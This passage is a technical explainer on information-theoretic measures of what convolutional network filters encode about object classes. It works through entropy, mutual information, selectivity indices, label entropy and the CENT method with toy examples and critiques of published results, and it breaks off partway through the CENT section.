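# Information-theoretic measures of what convolutional filters encode about object classes

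## Filters, responses and the information they can carry

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that sorts images into classes, such as cats and dogs, by passing them through layers of small learned pattern detectors called filters. Every filter produces numbers for every image. Information theory, which dates from Claude Shannon's 1948 work on communication, offers several ways to measure, in bits, how much information those numbers carry about the object in the picture. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) used one such measure to track the layers of a network through training. In *Modeling Information Flow Through Deep Neural Networks*, Chaddad, Pedersoli and colleagues (2017) used the entropy of filter responses as a compact description of brain scans and photographs. Interpreting any of these measures requires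 knowing what it was calculated from, so the network is described first.

### From pixels to class scores

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, say three by three. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, usually with a constant (the bias) on top. Then it shifts the filter along and repeats the sum. *Cosmological model discrimination with Deep Learning* (2017) writes the operation, leaving out the bias, as

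FM(i, j) = Σₖ Σₗ I(i + k, j + l) · F(k, l)

where I is the image, F the filter and FM the feature map, the grid of responses that one filter gives to one image.

A 3×3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right detects vertical edges. On a patch of even brightness, the positive and negative products cancel and the response is 0. The response is 3 where black pixels (value 0) on the left meet white pixels (value 1) on the right, and −3 where the order is reversed. The sign of the response therefore depends on which side of the edge is brighter.

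The filter applies the same nine weights at every position in the image. *Statistical theory for image classification using deep convolutional neural networks* (2020) notes that this sharing reduces the model's complexity and training time. It also makes a feature map easy to read, since the size of each response reflects how well a patch matches the filter, and the response's position in the map corresponds to the patch's position in the image.

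A convolutional layer holds many filters and produces one feature map for each. The brain-scan network of Chaddad and colleagues has two convolutional layers with ten filters each. The first layer turns a three-dimensional scan of 64 × 64 × 64 points into ten maps of 32 × 32 × 32. Each filter in that layer therefore produces 32,768 numbers per brain, so "the response" of a filter needs a definition.

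Rectification then sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The edge filter's −3 becomes 0, which is also its response to a blank patch, so the output no longer distinguishes the two. The network still needs a nonlinear function of this kind. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that activation functions such as rectification keep a network from learning trivial linear combinations of its inputs.

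Many networks then apply pooling. *A Domain Decomposition-Based CNN-DNN Architecture for Model Parallel Training* (2023) describes a pooling layer as replacing the output at a location with a summary of nearby outputs, commonly their maximum or average. Pooling shrinks the map and makes it less sensitive to small shifts of the object in the picture. In global pooling, the extreme case, the window covers the entire map, so a single number per image remains.

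A filter in the second convolutional layer does the same multiplying and adding as one in the first, except that its input is the whole stack of first-layer feature maps. It can respond to combinations, such as a vertical edge beside a horizontal one. After the last convolutional layer the network flattens its maps into one long list of numbers and passes them through fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of the entire list. The final layer has one unit per class. The softmax function converts their scores z into probabilities that add up to 1:

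p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

With two classes and scores of 2 for cat and 0 for dog, the network outputs probabilities of 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for dog.

### How training sets the weights

The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them using labelled images. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, write it as the sum over the training images of −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y of image x. In the last example, the loss is 0.18 bits if the picture shows a cat and 3.07 bits if it shows a dog. The stochastic gradient descent algorithm takes a small batch of images, calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process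 with another batch.

Discriminative training changes the weights only to make the network better at separating the labelled training classes. The loss has no term that directly rewards describing the image faithfully or making distinctions that the labels leave out, though a filter may still learn such distinctions.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

A trained network is a deterministic map, as Achille and colleagues stress, so the same image always gives the same output. The uncertainty that information theory measures here comes from drawing an image at random from a population. Before seeing the image, we know neither its class C nor the response Y that a filter will give. Every quantity below therefore depends on both the filter and the population of images, and can change with the population even when the weights stay fixed.

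Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of Y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Entropy is at most log₂ N for N possible values, and it reaches this maximum when all of them are equally likely.

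Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable once somebody reveals the other. For the response given the class it is

H(Y|C) = Σ p(c) H(Y|C = c)

that is, the entropy of the response within each class, averaged over the classes. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty, and it comes out the same from either side:

I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) = H(C) − H(C|Y)

A small example illustrates all of these quantities. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, so H(C) is 1 bit, and that a filter outputs 1 for every cat and for half of the dogs, and 0 for the other dogs. The response is then 1 for three-quarters of all images, so H(Y) is 0.81 bits. The response has no uncertainty for cats and 1 bit for dogs, so H(Y|C), the average over the two classes, is 0.5 bits. The mutual information is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits.

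The mutual information can also be calculated as H(C) − H(C|Y). Only dogs produce a response of 0, so that response leaves no uncertainty about the class. A response of 1, which occurs three times in four, makes cat twice as likely as dog and leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. H(C|Y) is therefore 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits, as before.

Knowing the class reduces uncertainty about the response on average, but can increase it for a particular class. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.81 bits before we know the class and 1 bit once we know that the picture shows a dog.

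H(Y|C) measures how unpredictable a filter's response remains once the class is known. H(C|Y) measures how unpredictable the class remains once the response is known, which is what matters for recognising objects. In *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, Armano (2025) interprets the uncertainty about the output given the target as irrelevant information that the network has not removed, and the uncertainty about the target given the output as relevant information that is missing.

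The conditional entropy of a filter's response given the class, H(Y|C), can be low when the response carries no class information and high when it determines the class. A broken filter that outputs 0 for every image has H(Y|C) = 0, the lowest value possible, and reveals nothing about the class. A filter that responds differently to each of 1,000 images, half of them cats, has an H(Y|C) of almost 9 bits (log₂ 500). Yet its H(C|Y) is 0, because anyone with a list of which response belongs to which image could identify the class without error. Mutual information avoids this problem because it is zero exactly when response and class are independent. It can never exceed H(C), which for equally common classes is 1 bit with two classes, 3.3 bits with ten and just under 10 bits with a thousand.

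The cross-entropy loss is related to H(C|Y). Averaged over the whole population of images, it equals the true remaining uncertainty about the class given the image, plus a penalty for any error in the network's probabilities. Training therefore lowers an upper bound on uncertainty about the class, but does not directly minimise H(Y|C) for any filter.

Responses are real numbers, but the formulas above need discrete values, so researchers first sort the responses into bins. Chaddad and colleagues use histograms of 256 bins. For a smoothly spread response and fine bins, halving the bin width adds about one bit to both H(Y) and H(Y|C), and these additions nearly cancel in the mutual information. Readers therefore need to know the bins to interpret an entropy of 5 bits, for example.

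### Which response?

So far, Y has stood for a single number, but a filter produces a whole map. The three common ways to deal with this define different random variables.

One can draw an image, then draw a position in its feature map at random, and let Y be the response there. Chaddad and colleagues define Y similarly, as a scalar that stands for the responses in a feature map. This choice of Y is the easiest to make a histogram of, but it ignores where in the image each response occurred. It also adds a second source of randomness, because the response to a fixed image still depends on the position drawn.

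Y can also be a pooled value, with one number per image. *A novel statistical approach to analyze image classification* (2022) uses global max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in the map. Averaging over the map is also possible.

Finally, Y can be the whole map, which contains 32,768 numbers in the brain-scan network. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, a review of attempts to track information in networks during training, Geiger (2020) treats the full output of a layer or filter as the variable.

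A toy filter shows how much the choices can differ. Its map has four positions, two at the top and two at the bottom, and each response is 0 or 1. Cats and dogs are again equally common. In task A, a cat gives a response of 1 at one position, chosen at random, and a dog at two. In task B, cats give a response of 1 at both top positions and dogs at both bottom ones.

| Choice of Y | Task A: uncertainty about Y once the class is known (bits) | Task A: mutual information with the class (bits) | Task B: mutual information with the class (bits) |
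| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response at a random position | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average over the map | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum over the map | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole map | 2.29 | 1 | 1 |

Every row uses the same filter and the same images, yet in task A the class information ranges from zero to the maximum possible for two classes. One researcher could therefore report 0.05 bits and another 1 bit without disagreeing. Mutual information and conditional entropy values cannot be compared when they are based on different choices of Y.

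The whole map always carries at least as much class information as any summary of it, but it nearly always carries too much to be useful. Geiger points out that on a finite dataset most networks send distinct images to distinct outputs, so each output identifies its image and therefore the label. A layer with random weights can therefore score as well as a trained one. The pooled value and the random-position response avoid this problem by discarding most of the map, but they may also discard the information that matters.

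### Why later layers cannot add class information

Class, image and response form a chain. The class influences which picture we draw, and the picture fixes the response. The response has no access to the class except through the picture. For any chain of this kind a theorem called the data processing inequality holds, and with X for the image it reads

I(C;Y) ≤ I(C;X)

A filter's response cannot hold more information about the class than the image did.

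The proof takes two lines. It uses conditional mutual information, which *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) describes as the amount one expects to learn about one variable from another when one already knows a third. The information that image and response together hold about the class splits up in two ways:

I(C;X,Y) = I(C;X) + I(C;Y|X) = I(C;Y) + I(C;X|Y)

Once we know the image, the response adds no information about the class, so I(C;Y|X) is zero. Therefore I(C;X) = I(C;Y) + I(C;X|Y), and since the last term cannot be negative, I(C;Y) ≤ I(C;X). The last term is the class information that the filter loses, which a person who has seen the response could still get from the image. *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (2018) shows that the two sides are equal when the chain also holds with the image and the response swapped, so that the response alone contains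 all the class information in the image.

The argument repeats for each layer. If L₁, L₂ and so on are the complete outputs of successive layers, each computed only from the one before, Geiger gives the ordering as

I(C;L₁) ≥ I(C;L₂) ≥ … ≥ I(C;Lₘ)

A filter's response can carry no more information about the class than its input does. Chaddad and colleagues also state this bound, but for a chain that runs from input through response to class, for which the data processing inequality gives the reverse. Rectification is a simple example of how class information can be lost. If a filter's response were −3 for every cat and −1 for every dog, it would carry a full bit about the class before rectification and nothing after, because both values would become zero.

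The ordering applies only to complete layers. A single filter in the second layer can carry more class information than any single filter in the first, because it combines many of them. For example, two first-layer filters might each output 0 or 1 with equal chance, agreeing whenever the picture shows a cat and differing whenever it shows a dog. Neither filter alone reveals anything about the class. A second-layer filter that adds them outputs 0 or 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, so it carries the full bit of class information, which the first layer as a whole already had. The theorem also holds for networks with connections that skip layers, where a layer that reads from two earlier ones can carry no more class information than those two carry jointly.

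Measured values sometimes break the ordering. Geiger reports that several authors have seen this, and attributes it to their plotting estimates. If a researcher bins each layer separately, the binned versions need not form a chain, because the second layer is computed from the first layer's exact outputs, not from their bins. With sensible bins and enough images, the ordering for class information should hold approximately, so a clear rise in estimated class information from one complete layer to the next is a reason to check the estimator.

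Class information can only shrink on its way through the network, but later layers are still useful because they put what they keep into a form that the final weighted sums can use. Mutual information doesn't capture this benefit because it measures how much information is present, regardless of how hard it is to extract. For example, the pixels of a photograph determine its class about as well as anything can, but no simple rule applied to them will identify a cat. Geiger also points out that a layer may contain everything needed for the label while the rest of the network is unable to use it, for instance because a narrow layer follows. Usable information, the part that a specified family of predictors can extract, is a separate quantity.

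In practice, researchers often train a classifier on the responses and test how well it performs. Chaddad and colleagues use a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees that vote on the class. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the data, with a random choice of features at every split. They score the forest by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn member of one class gets a higher score than a randomly drawn member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. An AUC does not translate into bits. For example, the second-layer filter above, which gives 0 or 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, carries all the class information, but ranking the images by its raw response gives an AUC of 0.5. A random forest would reach 1 because it can separate the middle value from the other two.

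## Scoring one filter: conditional entropy, mutual information and selectivity

The measures are easiest to compare on filters whose behaviour we know exactly. Suppose there are four equally common classes, and each filter outputs 1 for an image if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. Real filters give graded responses, but reducing them to 1s and 0s can reduce classification performance only slightly. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) replaced every positive response in a trained network with 1, then trained classifiers on the result using PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes. Mean average precision, which reaches 100 when every image of a class ranks above all the others, fell only from 74.1 to 73.7 for the last layer before the class scores, but from 25.1 to 17.7 for the first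 convolutional layer.

Filter A fires for 90% of the images in class 1 and for 10% of those in each of the other classes. Filter B fires for 90% of the images in classes 1 and 2 and for 10% of those in classes 3 and 4. Filter C never fires, and filter D fires for half of the images in every class.

The table below gives the entropies of these filters and their class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience:

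selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the filter's mean response to the class with the highest mean, and μ_rest is its mean response to all other classes. For an on/off filter, the mean response is the chance that it fires.

| Filter | Chance of firing for classes 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Entropy of the response (bits) | Conditional entropy given the class (bits) | Mutual information with the class (bits) | Class selectivity index |
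| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.412 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.42 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |
| D | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have the same conditional entropy because a 90% chance of firing is as predictable as a 10% chance. Either way, someone who knows the class can guess the response correctly nine times in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Overall, A fires 30% of the time and B fires 50% of the time. B's response is therefore harder to predict without the class, and knowing the class removes more uncertainty about it.

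The same difference appears in how well each response predicts the class. When A fires, the image belongs to class 1 three times in four, but A fires for fewer than a third of images, and when it doesn't fire, the other three classes are equally likely. Either response from B narrows the class to two candidates with 90% confidence, but neither singles out one class. B has the higher mutual information, although A's selectivity index is almost twice as high.

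Filter C behaves like the broken filter described earlier, and a ranking by low H(Y|C) would put it first. Low conditional entropy indicates class information only when H(Y) is fixed. For example, filters B and D both have an H(Y) of 1 bit, and B's conditional entropy is lower by the 0.531 bits of information that it carries. Thresholding every filter at its median response would fix H(Y) at 1 bit, since each filter would fire half of the time, and I(Y;C) would then equal 1 − H(Y|C). Rectification often makes this impossible because more than half of the responses are zero. In the network that Agrawal and colleagues studied, only about 28% of the responses in the fifth convolutional layer were above zero.

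High entropy is no better a guide. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, discuss an earlier proposal to use H(Y) to decide which units to remove from a network. Low entropy rules out much class information, because I(Y;C) cannot exceed H(Y). But as they point out, a unit with high entropy may respond to something that varies a lot and has nothing to do with the class, as filter D does.

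### Variation between classes, between images and within an image

When Y is the response at a random position in the feature map, the conditional entropy H(Y|C) combines variation across positions within an image with variation across images of the same class. Suppose filter D has a texture version that fires at half of the positions in every image, and a brightness version that fires at every position in half of the images of each class and nowhere in the rest. For both versions, Y = 1 with probability 1/2 in every class, so H(Y) and H(Y|C) are both 1 bit.

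Splitting the entropy once more separates the two versions. Write X for the image. The definition of mutual information gives

H(Y) = I(Y;C) + H(Y|C)

The same definition holds within each class, with the image now as the second variable:

H(Y|C) = I(Y;X|C) + H(Y|X,C)

Once we know the image, the only remaining uncertainty is which position we will draw, and the class tells us nothing about that. H(Y|X,C) is therefore the same as H(Y|X), and substituting gives

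H(Y) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C) + H(Y|X)

I(Y;C) measures how much the responses differ between classes, I(Y;X|C) how much they differ between images of the same class, and H(Y|X) how much they vary within a single image. In the texture version of D, the whole bit of entropy comes from variation within images. In the brightness version, it comes from variation between images of the same class. If a filter fired at every position in images of classes 1 and 2 and at no position in images of classes 3 and 4, the whole bit would come from variation between classes.

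*Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (Kirsch, Lyle and Gal, 2020) gives the same identity for a network's internal representation of an image. In that paper, H(Y|X) comes from noise inside the network, such as dropout, which switches units off at random, whereas in this report it comes from sampling a position. The paper calls I(Y;X|C) "redundant information" because predicting the label does not require it. The term does not refer to two filters duplicating each other.

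If Y is a pooled value, H(Y|X) is zero and H(Y|C) comes entirely from differences between images of the same class. If Y is the response at a random position, H(Y|C) could fall during training because images of a class have begun to produce similar responses, or only because the feature maps have become more uniform. Chaddad and colleagues use "conditional entropy" to mean the histogram entropy of one image's responses, which belongs to the within-image term, H(Y|X).

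Within-image entropy is also one of the two main measures in CNNSlicer, an interactive tool that Shen and Shen (2020) describe in *An Information-theoretic Visual Analysis Framework for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The tool arranges everything a network produces in a four-dimensional array, indexed by input image, layer, channel (one filter's output) and epoch (one pass through the training images). The user selects a slice, such as one channel's maps for all images of a class, and the tool calculates the slice's entropy.

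Shen and Shen compute the within-image entropy by rescaling the responses to run from −1 to 1, sorting them into 32 equal bins and taking the entropy of the histogram, which can be at most 5 bits. They average the result over all images of a class and plot it for each class as training proceeds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the channels in layer 1 behaved much the same for every class, while those in layer 11 differed from class to class. Entropies were higher in the early layers, which Shen and Shen attribute to fine detail that later layers discard.

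Shen and Shen also found that channel 31 in layer 3 had an entropy of only 1.80 bits for one class and low entropy for the other classes. When they projected its feature maps back to the pixels, the images had less detail than those from channel 23, which had a higher entropy. They conclude that the channel's filter distils the input too much.

Within-image entropy can't support that conclusion by itself, because it doesn't measure class information. A filter that fires at 90% of positions in every cat picture and at 10% in every dog picture has a within-image entropy of 0.469 bits for both classes, yet its response at a random position carries 0.531 bits about the class. Another filter might fire at half of the positions in every cat picture, but everywhere in half of the dog pictures and nowhere in the rest. Its within-image entropy is 1 bit for cats and 0 for dogs, yet its response at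 a random position carries no information about the class, although the whole map would identify the class without error. The differences between classes in layer 11 are therefore evidence that the maps depend on the class, but they don't measure how many bits the maps carry about it.

To compute the entropy between images, Shen and Shen treat each image, or each feature map, as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. They convert the distance d between two nearby points into a similarity exp(−d/σ), where the scale σ is adjusted to the surroundings of each point. They average each pair's similarities in the two directions, rescale the results so that they add up to 1 over all pairs, and take the entropy. It is high when the similarity is spread evenly over many pairs. This entropy differs from I(Y;X|C) because its outcomes are pairs of images, not responses.

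They calculated this entropy for sets of MNIST handwritten digits with 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 images per class, and obtained 19.9, 23.0, 24.1 and 25.2 bits. Training converged faster on the larger sets, so they conclude that diverse data speed up convergence. But a larger set contains more pairs, which raises the entropy even if the added images are no more varied than the first ones. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity.

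CNNSlicer also estimates the mutual information between channels in two different layers, using a two-dimensional histogram of the distances between images in each channel. Shen and Shen call the result channel capacity, but capacity is the maximum mutual information over all input distributions, and their estimate is for one set of images. The mutual information between layer 1 and a later layer decreased from layer 3 to layer 5 to layer 7. This is consistent with a network that discards detail, but the calculation again does not use the class.

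For each of the ten digits, the tool plots the uncertainty about the true label given the predicted label, and the reverse. Shen and Shen warn that low entropy in these plots does not necessarily mean good performance, because a network that puts every image into one wrong class can also have low entropy. Filter C has the same problem.

### Label entropy

Agrawal and colleagues used a five-step procedure to measure how mixed the classes are among a filter's strong responses.

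1. Run N labelled images through the network. Each image gives a p × p feature map for the filter, 6 × 6 in the fifth convolutional layer.
2. Attach the image's label to each of the p² responses in its map, and put all Np² labelled responses into one list.
3. Choose a threshold, keep the responses at or above it, and calculate the entropy of their labels.
4. Repeat for other thresholds and plot the entropy against the threshold.
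5. Take the area under this curve. A small area means a selective filter.

For example, suppose a filter gives responses of 9, 8, 6 and 2 to cats and 7, 4, 3 and 1 to dogs. With a threshold of 0, all eight responses count and the label entropy is 1 bit. With a threshold of 5, three cats and one dog remain, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. With a threshold of 7.5, only cats remain and the entropy is zero. The area depends on the units of the response as well as on the labels, so comparing filters requires a common threshold scale. Otherwise, doubling all of a filter's responses would double its area.

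At any one threshold, label entropy is the class uncertainty that remains when the filter fires. H(C|Y) also includes the uncertainty that remains when the filter does not fire, and weights the two by how often each case occurs. Among the four filters above, label entropy is 1.21 bits for A, 1.47 bits for B and the full 2 bits for D. A is therefore more selective than B by label entropy, although B has the higher mutual information.

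Measures that ignore how often a filter fires can be misleading. A filter that fires for one in a hundred images of class 1, and for nothing else, gets the best possible label entropy (0) and class selectivity index (1), but its mutual information with the class is only 0.005 bits.

Agrawal and colleagues applied their measure to AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers (conv-1 to conv-5) and two fully connected layers (fc-6 and fc-7) before the one that outputs class scores. They first trained the network on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Then they fine-tuned it by continuing the training on a smaller set, to detect the 20 PASCAL object classes. To calculate label entropy they used only the part of each photograph inside a hand-drawn box around the object, so that a filter couldn't appear selective just because certain backgrounds go with certain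 objects. They scored a layer by sorting its filters from most to least selective and averaging the areas over the top part of the list.

Selectivity for the 20 classes rose from layer 1 to layer 7, both before and after fine-tuning. The effect of fine-tuning was measured with three versions of the measure. The first counts every position equally, as described above. The second, a weighted version, adds up the responses for each label instead of counting them, so strong responses matter more. The third keeps only the strongest response in each map. The table gives the percentage by which fine-tuning lowered the average area for the most selective tenth of filters in each layer, so a positive number is a gain in selectivity.

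| Layer | Every position counted equally | Positions weighted by response | Strongest response only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv-1 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| conv-2 | −0.71 | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| conv-3 | −1.14 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| conv-4 | −0.54 | −0.10 | 0.93 |
| conv-5 | 0.97 | 5.84 | 4.87 |
| fc-6 | 6.52 | 9.59 | 6.52 |
| fc-7 | 5.17 | 20.58 | 5.17 |

The largest changes are in fc-6 and fc-7, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly affects the top layers. However, the result for conv-5 depends on how responses are counted. Its score barely changes when every position counts equally, but changes almost as much as fc-7's when only the strongest response counts. The two fully connected layers score the same either way because their maps have a single position. When the strongest-response scores are averaged over all the filters in a layer, not just the top tenth, the gain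 is larger for conv-5 (1.62%) than for fc-7 (0.44%).

They also tested how much the changes in the earlier layers contribute to performance. Updating only fc-6 and fc-7 during fine-tuning gave a mean average precision of 53.3 on the detection task, compared with 54.1 when they updated the whole network. With roughly three times as many training boxes, the gap widened, with scores of 56.0 and 59.2. The idea that fine-tuning mainly changes these two layers therefore holds best when there is little new data.

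Label entropy also doesn't measure how many images of a class a filter misses. Agrawal and colleagues note a similar problem with listing the images that activate a filter most strongly, because even if the top ten are all cats, we don't know how the filter responds to other cats. They therefore looked for "grandmother cells", a term from neuroscience for cells that respond only to one specific thing, such as one's grandmother. Such a filter needs high precision (most images above the threshold belong to the class) and high recall (most images of the class are above the threshold). In conv-5 they found filters of roughly this kind for only a few classes, among them bicycles, people, cars and cats.

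Researchers still use label entropy. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) applies it to features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a vision model's responses as combinations of features, most of which are inactive for any given image. An entropy of zero means all of a feature's reference images have the same label. As with filters, the entropy does not measure what proportion of the images with that label activate the feature.

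### Class selectivity and Kullback-Leibler selectivity

To calculate a convolutional filter's class selectivity index, Morcos and colleagues average its feature map to get one number per image, then average these numbers over the test images of each class. For rectified responses, the index runs from 0, when the mean response is the same for all classes, to 1, when the filter responds to only one class. They acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of information, since a unit with a little information about every class would score low. Similarly, B scores lower than A because its strong response to class 2 raises the mean for "all other classes".

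The two measures also diverge in real networks. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales each filter's responses to a standard mean and spread during training. Batch normalisation made the filters less selective by the index but increased their mutual information with the class. They interpret this as a shift from filters with concentrated class information (like A in the table) to filters with information about several classes (like B). Someone who calculated only the selectivity index could have wrongly concluded that batch normalisation removes class information from individual filters.

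The index uses only mean responses, so it misses any class difference that leaves the means equal. The earlier filter that gives 0 or 2 for cats and 1 for dogs has an index of 0 because its mean response is 1 for both. The index also changes if we add a constant to every response. Adding 1 to the output of filter A lowers its index from 0.80 to 0.27 but doesn't change its mutual information.

The class selectivity index has a further weakness when there are many classes. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) calculated several selectivity measures for the same units of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Of the 2,239 units they examined in fc-7, 1,487 had an index above 0.9, which means that the mean response to the top class was more than 19 times the mean for the rest. This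 can overstate a unit's selectivity, because a unit that gives zero for most photographs has a very low mean for the rest.

One of their examples is a unit in fc-6 with an index of 0.92. Among the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, so a researcher who looked only at those would call it a butterfly detector. But the set contained 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 of them produced no response. A threshold high enough to exclude almost everything else finds only 59 of the 1,241. At the threshold that best balances finding Monarchs against rejecting other images, nearly all the images that pass show something else, because fewer than two in a thousand photographs show Monarchs. Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors, and recommend measures based on hits and false alarms. Those measures are better for deciding whether a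 unit detects a class, but less suitable for measuring class information in general, because filter B would be a poor detector of every class yet carries more information than filter A.

Mutual information has its own difficulty with rare classes. A perfect Monarch detector, which fired for all 1,241 Monarchs and nothing else, would carry only 0.018 bits about the class, because most of the time its silence merely rules out one unlikely possibility. Amjad and colleagues proposed Kullback-Leibler selectivity with units of this kind in mind. For each class c, they compare the distribution of responses within the class to the distribution over all images:

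D(c) = Σ p(y|c) log₂ [p(y|c) / p(y)]

They call D(c) the specific information of the class, and define Kullback-Leibler selectivity as its largest value over all classes. For the perfect Monarch detector it is 9.2 bits. For filter A, the specific information of class 1 is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.7) = 1.15 bits

and that of each other class is 0.17 bits. Filter A's Kullback-Leibler selectivity is therefore 1.15 bits, which is more than the entire entropy of its response. For filter B, D(c) is 0.531 bits for every class, so its selectivity is 0.531 bits.

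Mutual information is the average of D(c) over the classes, weighted by how common they are. Kullback-Leibler selectivity is the maximum of D(c), so it is never smaller than mutual information. The two are equal whenever D(c) is the same for every class, as it is for filter B, where both are 0.531 bits. Amjad and colleagues say they are equal only when both are zero, but filter B is a counterexample.

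Taking the maximum makes the score depend on a single class. Amjad and colleagues describe a layer in which one class is so easy to recognise that it gives the maximum for every unit. Every unit would then score high, even if none helped to tell the remaining classes apart. Amjad and colleagues suggest keeping all the D(c) values for each unit rather than only the maximum.

They also define two measures that never exceed mutual information. Labelled mutual information is the most information the response provides about any single yes-or-no question "is this class c?". Subset separation also allows questions about groups of classes, such as "is this class 1 or class 2?". For filter A, both measures are 0.412 bits, the same as its mutual information. For filter B, the best single-class question gives only 0.172 bits, but the question about classes 1 and 2 together gives the full 0.531 bits.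 Comparing the two measures shows that B is a filter for a group of classes, which neither mutual information nor the selectivity index can show alone. Subset separation is impractical with many classes, though, because the number of possible groups doubles with each added class.

Amjad and colleagues measured entropy, mutual information and Kullback-Leibler selectivity in fully connected networks, after reducing each response to on or off. All three generally rose from the first hidden layer to the second in networks trained on digits and on pictures of clothing, though in the clothing networks the rise in Kullback-Leibler selectivity appeared only when they used finer bins. The trend was less clear in larger networks trained on CIFAR-10. The general rise agrees with the rise in selectivity that Agrawal and colleagues found in a convolutional network, and it doesn't conflict with the data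 processing inequality, which applies only to complete layers. Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing these scores across layers, partly because of their results from removing units.

### Measures from 2026

Several papers from 2026 calculate mutual information separately for each class or concept. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) studies spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses. It measures the mutual information between whether a unit spikes and the class of the image, and also produces a profile with one value per class. Units with more connections tended to have more information about the class, most clearly between the last two layers.

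Each value in such a profile is the information the filter's response gives about whether an input belongs to a particular class. Filter A's profile is 0.412, 0.053, 0.053 and 0.053 bits, which picks out class 1. Filter B has 0.172 bits for all four classes, even though it responds very differently to the first two classes than to the last two. The values are equal because a lack of response from B is as informative about class 3 as a response is about class 1. The profile should therefore be reported with the mean response to each class.

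*ConceptTracer* (2026) turns the profile into a selectivity score. It calls the mutual information between a neuron and a concept the neuron's "saliency" for that concept, and defines selectivity as that saliency divided by the neuron's total saliency over all concepts. If we treat the four classes as concepts, A's selectivity for class 1 is 0.72 and B's is 0.25 for every class. *ConceptTracer* notes that the score tends to be higher when the list of concepts is shorter. If we kept the same images but listed only classes 1 and 2, A's score for class 1 would rise from 0.72 to 0.89 with no change in the filter, so scores from different lists are not comparable.

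*ConceptTracer* uses permutation tests to check whether a score could have arisen by chance, comparing it with scores from randomly shuffled data. The related *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which studies networks that process tables of data, instead compares each neuron with the others. It finds the fraction of neurons that have at least as much information about the concept, converts this fraction into a "surprisal" that is higher for smaller fractions, and calculates the shares from the surprisals. Because the score is relative to the network, the most informative of 1,000 neurons gets the same surprisal whether it has one bit of information about the concept or a hundredth of a bit, if there are no ties.

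## The CENT method: response entropy as a description of an image

The measures in the last section score a filter by comparing its responses to many labelled images. Chaddad and colleagues proposed using the entropy of filter responses to describe a single image whose class is unknown. They compute the entropy of each feature map's histogram in a trained network, then give these entropies to a separate classifier. They call the entropies CENT features, short for conditional entropy, and report that a classifier using them classifies brain scans better than the original network does. Nasiri (2020), in *Modeling Information Flow Through Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a master's thesis supervised by two of the same researchers, added an interpretation of the theory and tests on photographs.

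### From tuned filters to low entropy

Chaddad and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. Once we have seen the response Y of a filter set F, the probability of each class is

p(C|Y,F) ∝ p(Y|C,F) p(C|F)

If all classes are equally likely beforehand, the best guess is the class under which the observed response is most probable. They infer that good filters concentrate the responses within each class as tightly as possible, which means a low H(Y|C,F), and that a value of zero allows perfect classification. In their account, filtering helps because conditioning on the filters lowers the entropy:

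H(Y|C) ≥ H(Y|C,F)

The next step concerns training. A filter that picks up the same structure equally well in every class is no use for telling classes apart, so training favours filters that suit some classes better than others. Chaddad and colleagues therefore divide the classes into a group C′, for which the filters are informative, and a group C″, for which they are not. The overall conditional entropy is then the average of the two groups' entropies, weighted by how common each group is. They take the entropy to be lower for the first group:

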